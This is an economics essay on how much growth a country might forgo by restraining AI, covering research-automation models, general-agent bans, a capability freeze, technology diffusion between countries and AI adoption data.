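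Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which each improvement in AI takes a fixed time to deploy before it speeds up research. With any such delay, however short, the growth curve never becomes vertical. The proof assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system that also improves itself instantly in some other way.

A minimum generation time seems very likely. Ord's examples of feedback loops range from seconds, for an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making method. The fast loops improve only a small part of the whole, so they would probably run out of improvements unless the slow loops progressed too. An economy's loop also includes building factories and power stations, so the case for a minimum is stronger for GDP than for AI capability.

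A follower can fall far behind even if incomes remain finite. Suppose income rises each round by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, the leader goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. A follower one round behind is at 42 when the leader reaches 1,806, a 43-fold gap. One round later, the gap is 1,807-fold.

Ord thinks a milder path is plausible. Progress speeds up as automation shortens the rounds to their minimum length. If each round then multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth settles at a fast but steady rate. The cost of a delay in that phase is again e^(B × D), with a large *B*.

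### What a ceiling does to the gap

Fast growth must eventually reach physical limits such as land, energy or waste heat. If both economies face the same limits, the leader slows down first and the follower catches up.

Suppose growth starts at 16 percent a year and falls steadily as output approaches the ceiling, so that an economy at half the ceiling grows at 8 percent. A leader's output is almost 5 times that of a follower ten years behind on the same curve while both are far below the ceiling. The ratio falls to 3.0 when the leader reaches half the ceiling, 1.4 at 90 percent and 1.04 at 99 percent.

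The gap closes slowly. The leader needs 29 years to get from half the output ceiling to 99 percent of it. If the ceiling were a thousand times today's output, the leader would first need 43 years to reach half of it. An economy that restrains automation could therefore spend two generations far behind before the ceiling narrowed the gap much.

Forethought argues that other countries would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless the leader had used its advantage to take control of new resources, such as solar energy in space. The income gap would then be permanent, because the leader's income could grow to a higher limit than theirs.

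### What output figures miss

To compute a gap ratio, statisticians have to use prices to combine the many different things each economy produces into a single quantity. If AI makes some things almost free, the ratio depends heavily on whose prices they use.

In a simple example, a restraining economy produces one legal contract and one haircut per person, at $1 each. An adopting economy produces a hundred contracts and one haircut per person. A haircut there still costs $1, but automation has cut the price of a contract to one cent. At the restraining economy's prices, output per person is $101 in the adopting economy and $2 in the restraining one, so the adopter looks about 50 times richer. At the adopter's prices, the figures are $2 and $1.01, so it looks about twice as rich. The Fisher index, a common compromise, takes the geometric mean of the two ratios and gives 10, which is as arithmetically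 correct as the other two results.

*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes a related problem with growth rates. Real growth is an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. Once a good is so abundant that people hardly spend money on it, further increases barely count. For example, anyone with an internet connection can open unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, but this huge increase in the supply of old books has had almost no effect on GDP because readers spend their money on new ones.

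New goods can even lower measured growth. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1 percent a year. People have as much food as before, plus music, but they shift their spending towards the music, so measured growth falls towards 1 percent. Trammell concludes that full automation could bring an explosion in prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

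Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which countries are better off in any given year. A gap that statisticians measure directly between two countries is therefore more reliable than one calculated by compounding decades of growth rates, as the formulas here do. Even the direct comparison would be harder if the adopting economy mostly produced things that the restraining one lacked.

The quantity of AI output is already growing much faster than spending on it. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by about 144 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. Over the same period, the price of AI output of a given quality fell by about 94 percent a year. Adjusted for quality, US production of AI grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

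Very little of this shows up in GDP. Prices fall almost as fast as quantities rise, and most AI output is an input to other products, so national accounts subtract it to avoid counting it twice. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into final goods, they would have raised real US GDP by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. In that case, a country that had avoided AI would have given up much more than the productivity statistics suggest.

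Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound, and the true effect is probably much smaller. The quality adjustment rests on benchmark scores, but a higher score does not make a model proportionally more valuable to a firm that uses it to summarise emails. Economists also suspected that computers and the internet were producing unmeasured growth, but the amount they found was too small to explain the slowdown in productivity. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to be different only if it begins to replace human labour on a large scale, because people would then no longer limit how much the economy can use it.

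Free services are another omission. Brookings notes that firms also add AI features to existing software without raising the price, so users save time that never appears as extra output. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average among users was $124.50, but the median was $11.40, so a small group gets most of the benefit. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the survey, the total annual value reached $183 billion by July, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

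That is still well under 1 percent of US GDP. An economy that restrains automation can get a similar benefit by letting its citizens use foreign chatbots, in which case the GDP gap may overstate the difference in living standards. Banning them would deprive its people of a benefit that GDP figures mostly leave out.

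## How much of the gain depends on automating research and general agents

Safety researchers worry most about AI systems that do AI research, which could improve their own successors, and about general autonomous agents, which can carry out almost any task without supervision. A country that banned only these two kinds of AI might avoid much of the danger and still get most of the growth.

A ban on general agents would probably sacrifice much more growth than a ban on automating research. In most growth models, an economy can leave research to people and still grow several times faster than it does today, as long as machines take over ordinary production. But machines able to do ordinary production work would probably have to be general agents.

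### Diminishing returns to research

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which relates the growth of technology to the amount of research and to how advanced technology already is. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models built on it. A common version is:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

*R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *c* is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

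The ratio λ/β matters most. The review cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about 1/3. At that value, research effort has to rise eightfold (2^3) each time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate.

Suppose AI did all the research while production still needed people. Davidson's research loop would then operate, but doubling technology would only about double output, and with it research effort. This is far short of the eightfold rise needed to sustain the loop, so the loop would weaken. In the long run, technology would grow half as fast as population, instead of a third as fast. If population grew at 1 percent a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

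The transition could still be worth a great deal. If research effort rose a hundredfold and stayed there, technology would reach 4.6 times its starting level before its growth slowed to the old rate. A hundredfold increase in research effort is conceivable. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years.

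### Why automating production is enough

Full automation of production raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, even if research never speeds up. Trammell and Korinek show this in a model that includes a fixed supply of land and other natural resources:

long-run growth = growth of technology / (1 − capital's share of income)

Capital earns about a third of income today. At that share, output grows by 1.5 percent a year if technology improves by 1 percent a year. Under full automation, capital would earn everything except the share going to natural resources, which is currently below 5 percent. With a capital share of 95 percent, the same improvement in technology would make output grow by 20 percent a year, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit what extra machines can add.

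The 20 percent growth rate is sensitive to small changes in capital's share of income when that share is near 100 percent. If natural resources earned 10 percent of income, growth would be 10 percent.

A country could therefore ban AI researchers, rely on human ones, and still grow at many times today's rate once someone had invented machines that can do all the work. AI researchers would probably invent them sooner, but Trammell and Korinek argue that such machines would eventually become profitable anyway, because rising wages make even an expensive robot worth buying. If so, a ban on automated research would delay most of the gain but not prevent it, and the loss would depend on the length of the delay.

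### How feedback between sectors changes the answer

A more recent model gives research a much larger role. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research and automates just 5 percent of other sectors. Within six years, growth in this economy rises without limit, which is called a singularity.

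The model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, the number of AI researchers an economy can run depends on its software efficiency multiplied by the power of its chips. Suppose doubling research effort eventually raises software efficiency by a factor of 1.6 and chip power by a factor of 1.3. If AI does only the software research, doubling the effort supports only 1.6 times as many AI researchers, which is less than double, so the feedback loop fades. It also fades if AI does only the chip research. If AI does both, doubling the effort supports about 2.1 times as many (2^0.7 × 2^0.4), and the loop accelerates.

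Higher output also pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues find that growth explodes when these technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. Trammell and Korinek's review contains a simpler condition of the same kind. If machines do all the research, growth explodes when

λ/β + α > 1

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines grows by 1 percent. It is about a third today and would be 1 under full automation.

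| What AI automates | λ/β | α | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only, with average returns | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Research only, using copies of the best researchers | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Research only, with returns like those in AI software | above 1 | 0.33 | above 1.33 |
| Research and production, with average returns | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The two papers differ mostly in which row they emphasize. An average over the whole economy hides large differences between fields. Trammell and Korinek report that λ/β is above 1 for AI software and perhaps as high as 5 for semiconductors, before allowing for other inputs and for ideas borrowed from other industries. They therefore conclude that automating research alone may not produce explosive growth, without ruling it out. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress, where returns have been unusually high.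 An extra 5 percent of automation might make little difference in the first row, but it could push an economy already close to the threshold over it.

The six-year figure needs some caution because the delays between rounds of improvement that Ord and Li and colleagues describe would keep real growth from becoming infinite. Davidson and colleagues also find that, with bottlenecks, the result holds only if task automation advances fast enough. A ban on automated software research could still be costly even if growth stays finite. If their model is roughly right, the ban would remove the main source of acceleration, and the country that imposed it would wait much longer for the other gains from AI.

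### The case that research matters less

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that most people in the AI industry overrate research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 points of that to private research and development (R&D), and including public research raises this to about 0.4 points, a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from workers having more and better equipment. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating ordinary jobs.

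Barnett and Erdil expect a shortage of computing power to limit any loop in which AI improves its own software. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and better ideas may be a poor substitute for experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same figure applied to researchers and chips, and each accounted for half of spending, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could raise effective research input only about fivefold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

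Their remaining argument, that research jobs require many abilities besides abstract reasoning, matters most for a selective ban. A US occupational survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists. Barnett and Erdil judged that reasoning alone would suffice for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so they expect AI to transform ordinary work before it takes over research.

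The historical figure of a fifth for research's share of growth is probably too low. Firms buy more equipment partly because research has made it better or cheaper. In a standard growth model with a capital share of a third, each point of growth in total factor productivity eventually adds 1.5 points to labour productivity, including the investment it induces. Counting that investment, research explains about a third of the growth. Past shares are also a weak guide to the effect of a hundredfold rise in research effort within a few years, which has never happened. Barnett and Erdil themselves accept that a technology used only to automate R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

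*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the order of events, arguing that AI companies have good reasons to automate their own research early: AI researchers are expensive, their work is lightly regulated, a bad idea does little harm if another one succeeds, and the companies have plenty of data on how the work is done. Chip research could also form its own feedback loop, which Barnett and Erdil don't discuss. The reply adds that even if broad automation contributes more to GDP, automating research on chips, cyberattacks and weapons could contribute more to national power. A government that cared mainly about its rank among rivals would then see a ban on research AI as a large loss, even if the ban barely affected household incomes.

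### What AI companies report about their own research

Since that debate in 2025, AI has begun to do a large amount of work inside the companies that develop it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. A follow-up report in November estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for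 users.

Research as a whole may speed up much less than this. OpenAI expects the tasks that agents do badly to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power also limits how many experiments they can run. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning.

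Google DeepMind has given two accounts of AI's role in its research that seem to conflict. In October, Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could be doing all of this without making each round of progress faster than the last.

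Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close AI progress is to sustaining itself, meaning that it would accelerate without more people or chips. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. Progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the score made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents came into use, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The figure has been rising, so they do not rule out that it will reach 15 percent soon.

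Even a self-sustaining loop might do little for the wider economy at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI training, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI could become very good at narrow tasks while its broad capabilities improve slowly. In that case, a country that banned self-improving systems would give up less growth than one would expect from the pace of AI progress.

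In August 2026, OpenAI confined its most advanced model, Astra, to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers devoted to training Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but they shifted enough to other models to offset about 85 percent of the decline. A country that banned one kind of AI could expect chips and engineers to move to permitted kinds in the same way, which would reduce the cost of the ban. However, the example covers only one week, and the replacement work may have been less valuable.

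### Keeping tools and forgoing general agents

Many advocates of restraint are attracted to a distinction proposed by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) locates the danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. It proposes that society forgo them, partly through limits on computing power and strict legal liability, and keep building AI tools that lack at least one of those qualities. Examples of such tools are a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that answers questions on any subject but takes no action, which is general but not autonomous.

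Science offers some of the best evidence for narrow tools. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts how proteins fold and needs no general abilities to do so. But developing a drug also involves preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and running trials. If people kept doing these tasks, narrow tools would speed up some steps, but their work would increasingly limit how fast drugs could be developed.

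A general agent might not be much faster there. Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who estimated the effect of weak links) points out in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's 2021 report, that new theories need new data. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people or machines to build one. Medicine loses little by forgoing general agents when the delay comes from nature, such as the years a patient takes to show a drug's long-term effects, but it could lose a lot when the delay comes from a shortage of skilled people in laboratories.

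In medical care, much of the benefit could come from AI systems that advise people and let them act. Davidson's reply to Benjamin Jones describes AI experts that guide workers in real time, and AI that does most of a professional's work while a qualified person approves the result. Large differences in pay between skilled and unskilled workers suggest that good guidance is worth a lot. A nurse with an expert adviser could treat more patients and treat them better. But each additional group of patients would still need a nurse, so the number of nurses would limit how many patients a hospital could treat.

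Robotics would lose the most without general agents. A robot that welds the same joint all day needs little generality, and a driverless car is autonomous but narrow. But a robot that repairs old houses has to plan its work and deal with whatever it finds behind the walls. Thousands of specialized robots could in principle cover the same range of tasks, but each would need its own design and training data, and people would have to coordinate their work. An economy therefore seems unlikely to reach full automation soon without systems that are both general and autonomous.

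The share of work that tools could take over therefore largely determines the cost of this policy. Latham-Proença's interpolation between today's growth and full automation gives a rough scale. Every further tenth of human tasks that machines take over multiplies growth before depreciation by about 1.13. Holding each growth rate constant for 25 years gives:

| Share of today's human tasks automated | Annual growth | Income after 25 years (start = 1) | Gap behind a fully automated economy |
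|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 1.6 | 38-fold |
| 25% | 4.4% | 3.0 | 21-fold |
| 50% | 7.7% | 6.4 | 9.8-fold |
| 75% | 12.1% | 17 | 3.6-fold |
| 90% | 15.4% | 36 | 1.7-fold |
| 100% | 18.0% | 63 | none |

If tools could automate half of human tasks, the economy would get only about a third of the extra growth that full automation would bring. After 25 years, its people would still be almost four times as rich as they would have been without AI, but they would have about a tenth of the income of people in a fully automated rival economy.

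The figures in the middle rows are probably too high for such a long period. Returns to machines still diminish under partial automation, so in Latham-Proença's underlying model 7.7 percent growth would eventually slow, and weak links would slow it sooner. No one has measured what share of tasks Aguirre's permitted tools could do. That share may be closer to a quarter than to three quarters, because much physical work requires a machine that can cope with surprises.

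A rule that allowed tools that help workers but not agents that replace them would also be hard to enforce. A firm that owns a good tool can often increase its profits by removing the person who operates it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that permanently steering technology towards helping workers would probably be very inefficient, and therefore very difficult. As general agents became more productive abroad, firms in an economy that restricted them would gain more from breaking the rule.

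### Freezing AI at its 2027 level

A government could also stop AI from becoming more intelligent and let firms keep finding uses for existing AI. In 2026 Barnett debated this with Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog. Barnett argued that AI able to replace human labour would eventually drive almost all improvement in living standards, so stopping AI would be like halting technology itself. Barnett compared pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880.

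McCluskey replied that if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as firms adapted existing systems to robots and other uses. McCluskey considered the remaining problems ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce and training them for particular jobs, and expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause by 2027. Barnett was confident that robots would not replace that much by then, with or without a pause.

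On Latham-Proença's scale, 5 percent growth would require machines to take over about 30 percent of the tasks people now do. Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario reaches 5.4 percent growth with AI involved in only 12 percent of work, so the forecast is not outlandish. But that scenario assumes AI keeps improving until 2030, and neither Barnett nor McCluskey modeled growth with AI systems that have stopped improving.

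McCluskey and Barnett disagree partly about what a freeze would cover. McCluskey assumed that work on robots would continue. Barnett pointed out that most proposals for a pause would limit the supply of AI chips, which developers also need to train robots, especially in simulation. Barnett accepted that the effect on robotics would be weaker, since a lack of data holds robots back more than a lack of computing power. Rules that restricted only the training of more capable general models would leave much more room for growth than a cap on all AI chips.

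Both could be right about the size of the loss. Growth of 5 percent would be more than double the recent US rate of about 2 percent, and most households would welcome it. But if continued improvement in AI would raise growth to 30 percent, a freeze that held it at 5 percent would give up 25 of the 28 percentage points AI could have added.

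## How followers copy, and how long it takes them

A country that falls behind can copy the leader's inventions by buying the machines, licensing the designs, hiring people who have used them, or taking products apart to see how they work. Copying is usually cheaper than inventing, which helps explain how China could grow at 9.5 percent a year for four decades. Copying is also the main reason to expect a smaller gap between leader and follower than the formulas for two isolated economies give. How much smaller depends on whether copying speeds up when invention does.

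### The Nelson-Phelps equation

The standard account comes from Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They distinguish the technology a country actually uses, *A*, from the level it would have if it adopted every known method at once, *T*. Each year the country closes a share *c* of the distance between them:

growth rate of A = c × (T − A) / A

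A country far behind the frontier has many proven methods left to copy, so it grows quickly. As it gets closer, fewer remain and its growth slows, until it grows exactly as fast as the frontier. From then on the ratio between the two stays constant:

T / A = 1 + (frontier growth / c)

If the frontier speeds up and *c* stays the same, this steady gap widens, even though the follower never stops copying.

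Suppose a follower closes 5 percent of its distance to the frontier each year and frontier technology improves by 1 percent a year (all rates here are continuous). In the steady state, frontier technology is 1 + 1/5, or 1.2, times the follower's level. Now suppose AI raises the frontier's growth to 10 percent a year.

| Years after the frontier speeds up | Frontier's growth | Follower's growth | Gap ratio in technology |
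|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10% | 3.8% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10% | 6.2% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10% | 9.0% | 2.8 |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% | 3.0 |

The follower eventually improves ten times as fast as before, but its technology still falls from 83 percent of the frontier level to 33 percent. To stay at 83 percent, it would have to close 50 percent of the distance to the frontier each year instead of 5 percent.

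Nelson and Phelps also describe a simpler model in which the follower trails by a fixed number of years. They find it unsatisfactory, because firms have more reason to hurry when the methods they lack are more profitable. In the example, the follower's lag shrinks from 18 years to 11 while the gap grows. If the lag had stayed at 18 years, the gap would have reached 6.2.

They argue that *c* depends on education. Better-educated American farmers tended to adopt new methods early, because they could judge from technical journals which ones were promising. Less educated farmers sensibly waited until a neighbour had succeeded. Education is therefore worth more when the frontier moves faster.

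A small change to the equation can leave the follower falling ever further behind. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, consider a version in which distance from the frontier also makes copying harder, because the newest methods may not suit a country with far less capital and skill. Without the follower's own inventions, its growth rate is c × (1 − A/T), which can never exceed *c*. With the same numbers as before, the steady gap is 1.25 when the frontier grows at 1 percent, almost the same as in the first version. When the frontier grows at 10 percent, the follower can grow at no more than 5 percent, so the gap widens forever.

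Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data favoured the more pessimistic one. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind in productivity, though this is weaker evidence than an independent test would give, because they estimated the threshold from the same data. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. But the threshold rises with the leader's rate of innovation, so much faster innovation could put countries with good schools below it too.

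### Two centuries of copying

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) provides the most thorough measurements of how technology spreads. It covers 25 technologies, from the mechanical spindle of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries, and plots the use of each over time. The curves have much the same shape everywhere, but some start later and some level off lower. The horizontal shift measures how many years after its invention a technology reached a country, and the vertical shift measures how intensively the country uses it.

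New technologies now reach countries much faster than they used to. Spindles took an average of 130 years to reach a country, cars 36, personal computers 14 and the internet 6. Arrival times have fallen most in poor countries, which has narrowed the gap between them and rich countries.

Countries have diverged, however, in how intensively they use technologies. The average country uses a technology at only 47 percent of the Western level, and the gap is wider for newer technologies than for the oldest ones. Comin and Mestieri calculate that the trends in arrival time and intensity together would have multiplied the income gap between Western and other countries by 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. Late arrival explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explains it in the twentieth.

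Intensity gaps may no longer be widening. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average country used steam and motor ships at about 75 percent of the Western level, cars at 27 percent, the internet at 47 percent and personal computers at 55 percent. These figures look more like a drop in the later nineteenth century followed by a partial recovery than a steady decline. However, they found that a continuous trend fitted better than a single break around 1860. They also do not try to explain why intensity differs, which a government hoping to catch up would most want to know.

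Despite this history, incomes across countries have on average been converging since about 1990, but unevenly. According to World Bank figures cited by Latham-Proença, income per head grew by 5.3 percent a year in China and 1.9 percent in the United States between 2016 and 2024, but shrank by 0.3 percent a year in Sub-Saharan Africa and 1.2 percent in Nigeria. At those rates, China's income per head rose by 30 percent relative to America's over the eight years, while the ratio of American to Sub-Saharan African income per head rose by 19 percent.

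Convergence is also slow where it does happen. Among economies with similar cultures and policies, such as the American states, the gap closes by about 2 percent a year, according to the textbook chapter *From Growth Theory to Growth Empirics*. At that pace, half the gap remains after 35 years. All of this evidence comes from periods when the richest countries were growing at around 2 percent a year, and nobody has observed catch-up growth behind a leader growing at 10 or 18 percent.

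### Where the ten-year lag comes from

Latham-Proença gives four reasons why developing countries would get the boost from AI about ten years late:

- Rich economies do more office and professional work, which AI will probably automate before physical work. Mali depends more on farming and mining.
- Robots and self-driving trucks are expensive, and poor countries have less money and pay higher interest.
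- Low wages make automation less worthwhile. If a robot costs $50,000 a year, it saves money by replacing a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but it loses $48,000 by replacing one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe.
- Machines need reliable electricity, internet connections, data and capable managers. A Chinese car factory already full of robots can easily add a better one, whereas Zambia would have to build the factory first.

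The model leaves out the different mix of work and combines the other reasons into a single number, the cost disadvantage. This is how many times worse the cost of a machine compares with the cost of labour in the poorer country. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, every country reaches that point for one task after another, but the poorer country reaches it later:

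lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years, a tenfold disadvantage takes about 3.3 halvings to close, so the lag is about ten years. Measuring the disadvantage by wages alone would exaggerate it, because a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's pay but also completes fewer accounts in a year.

The formula implies that the lag would shrink to five years if machine cost halved every 18 months. With the same full boost of 16 percentage points, the final gap would be 2.2 instead of 4.95. Faster progress in AI would open the gap sooner but leave it smaller, as long as the faster progress did not also raise the leader's eventual growth rate.

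Nobody can measure the cost disadvantage directly, so Latham-Proença bases the central value on Comin and Mestieri. Personal computers and the internet reached slow adopters about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones reached them about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years to allow for less intensive use, which gives a central value of ten years, and regards lags of 15 or 20 years as real possibilities.

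The essay that accompanies the model estimates that shortening the lag from ten years to nine would be worth $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output, to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. The estimate counts extra income over 25 years, discounted at 4 percent a year, and assumes that AI eventually automates everything and raises growth to 18 percent. The full ten-year lag costs $1.25 quadrillion, or an average of $125 trillion per year of lag. Removing the tenth year is worth less than that average, and removing the early years more, because each year removed raises income by a similar percentage but income is much lower when the lag is long.

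Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, raised the most damaging objection in comments on a draft. Historically, many followers never caught up with the leader, even years late, and much of the world still lacks reliable electricity. The few that caught up used low wages to enter export industries and invested the earnings in machines. AI might close that route by automating the low-wage work.

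The model treats less intensive use of AI as a few extra years of delay, which Latham-Proença accepts is probably too optimistic. A country that never used AI as intensively as the leader would get a smaller boost, however long it waited. If a follower could automate only three quarters of the tasks people now do, its growth would reach 12.1 percent while the leader's reached 18, and the gap would keep doubling about every twelve years. This assumption is the weakest step in the model because low intensity was the main cause of divergence in the twentieth century.

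AI could also make copying easier. A Nigerian chemical plant that cannot find enough chemical engineers might manage with an AI adviser. Latham-Proença hopes for this but doubts it will outweigh the obstacles.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, which produces text, images or code. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts from anonymized activity on Microsoft's products and adjusts for people who use other devices, including phones. The paper reports a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies.

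The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft (2026), and those for early 2026 come from a later Microsoft report (2026). The most recent figures come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Period | Rich countries ("Global North") | Developing countries ("Global South") | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
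| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the gap in percentage points has grown. But the ratio has hardly changed, so use has spread at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups.

Microsoft attributes the divide to unequal access to the internet, electricity and basic digital skills, and to models that have historically worked best in English (Arab News, *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, 2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak data, management and institutions. Latham-Proença's model has similar obstacles, but it also includes wages and the price of machines, which matter little to someone using a free chatbot.

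AI use also varies a great deal among rich countries. In the second quarter of 2026, about 70 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 64.3 percent in Singapore, 40.6 percent in South Korea, 33 percent in the United States and 24.7 percent in Japan. The United States has the leading developers but ranks only 21st, so a country does not need to build advanced AI to use it widely.

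These numbers are a poor guide to production, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a firm that has automated its accounts. Coverage is also poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). An International Monetary Fund study cited by Latham-Proença likewise finds much less use in poorer countries, but it relies on activity on Windows devices, so it provides little independent confirmation.

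### A rich country that abstains

Most of this evidence concerns countries that were slow because they were poor. A rich country that held back AI by choice would have high wages, cheap credit, a reliable power grid and plenty of office work to automate. In Latham-Proença's formula, such a country has almost no cost disadvantage. Even if machines were 25 percent more expensive to use there than in the leading economy, the lag would be only about a year. When the restrictions ended, nearly every task the leader had automated would already be worth automating there.

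But the formula covers only whether automation is profitable. Firms also have to install the machines, retrain people and reorganize their work, and they learn much of this by doing it. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. A country that did not adopt AI in its early years would lose little output at the time. It might lose more later, when its competitors' investments began to raise their productivity and its own firms were only starting to invest. It would also have fewer data centres, and fewer managers able to tell a good AI system from a bad one, the ability that Nelson and Phelps thought made copying fast.

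After a deliberate halt, a country like this could probably recover faster than Comin and Mestieri's averages imply. It would still take longer than a chatbot takes to spread in Singapore, since downloading an app requires no new factories.

### Could the leader block copying?

A follower can copy only what it can observe, buy or steal, and a leading country might try to prevent all three. Tom Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that this would be very hard. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their products abroad. Anyone who buys access to an AI model can train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Announcements can also help followers. When OpenAI presented its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power while answering, and Davidson believes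 that this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

Davidson also argues that much of the production might happen abroad. If the United States led in AI, it would have an enormous supply of digital labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would still be elsewhere. The most profitable use of American AI might be to direct German workers in German factories. The new robots would then be built in Germany, and they would build more robots there. Washington could ban such AI sales, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. Davidson therefore expects a serious attempt to block copying only if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies set out together to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

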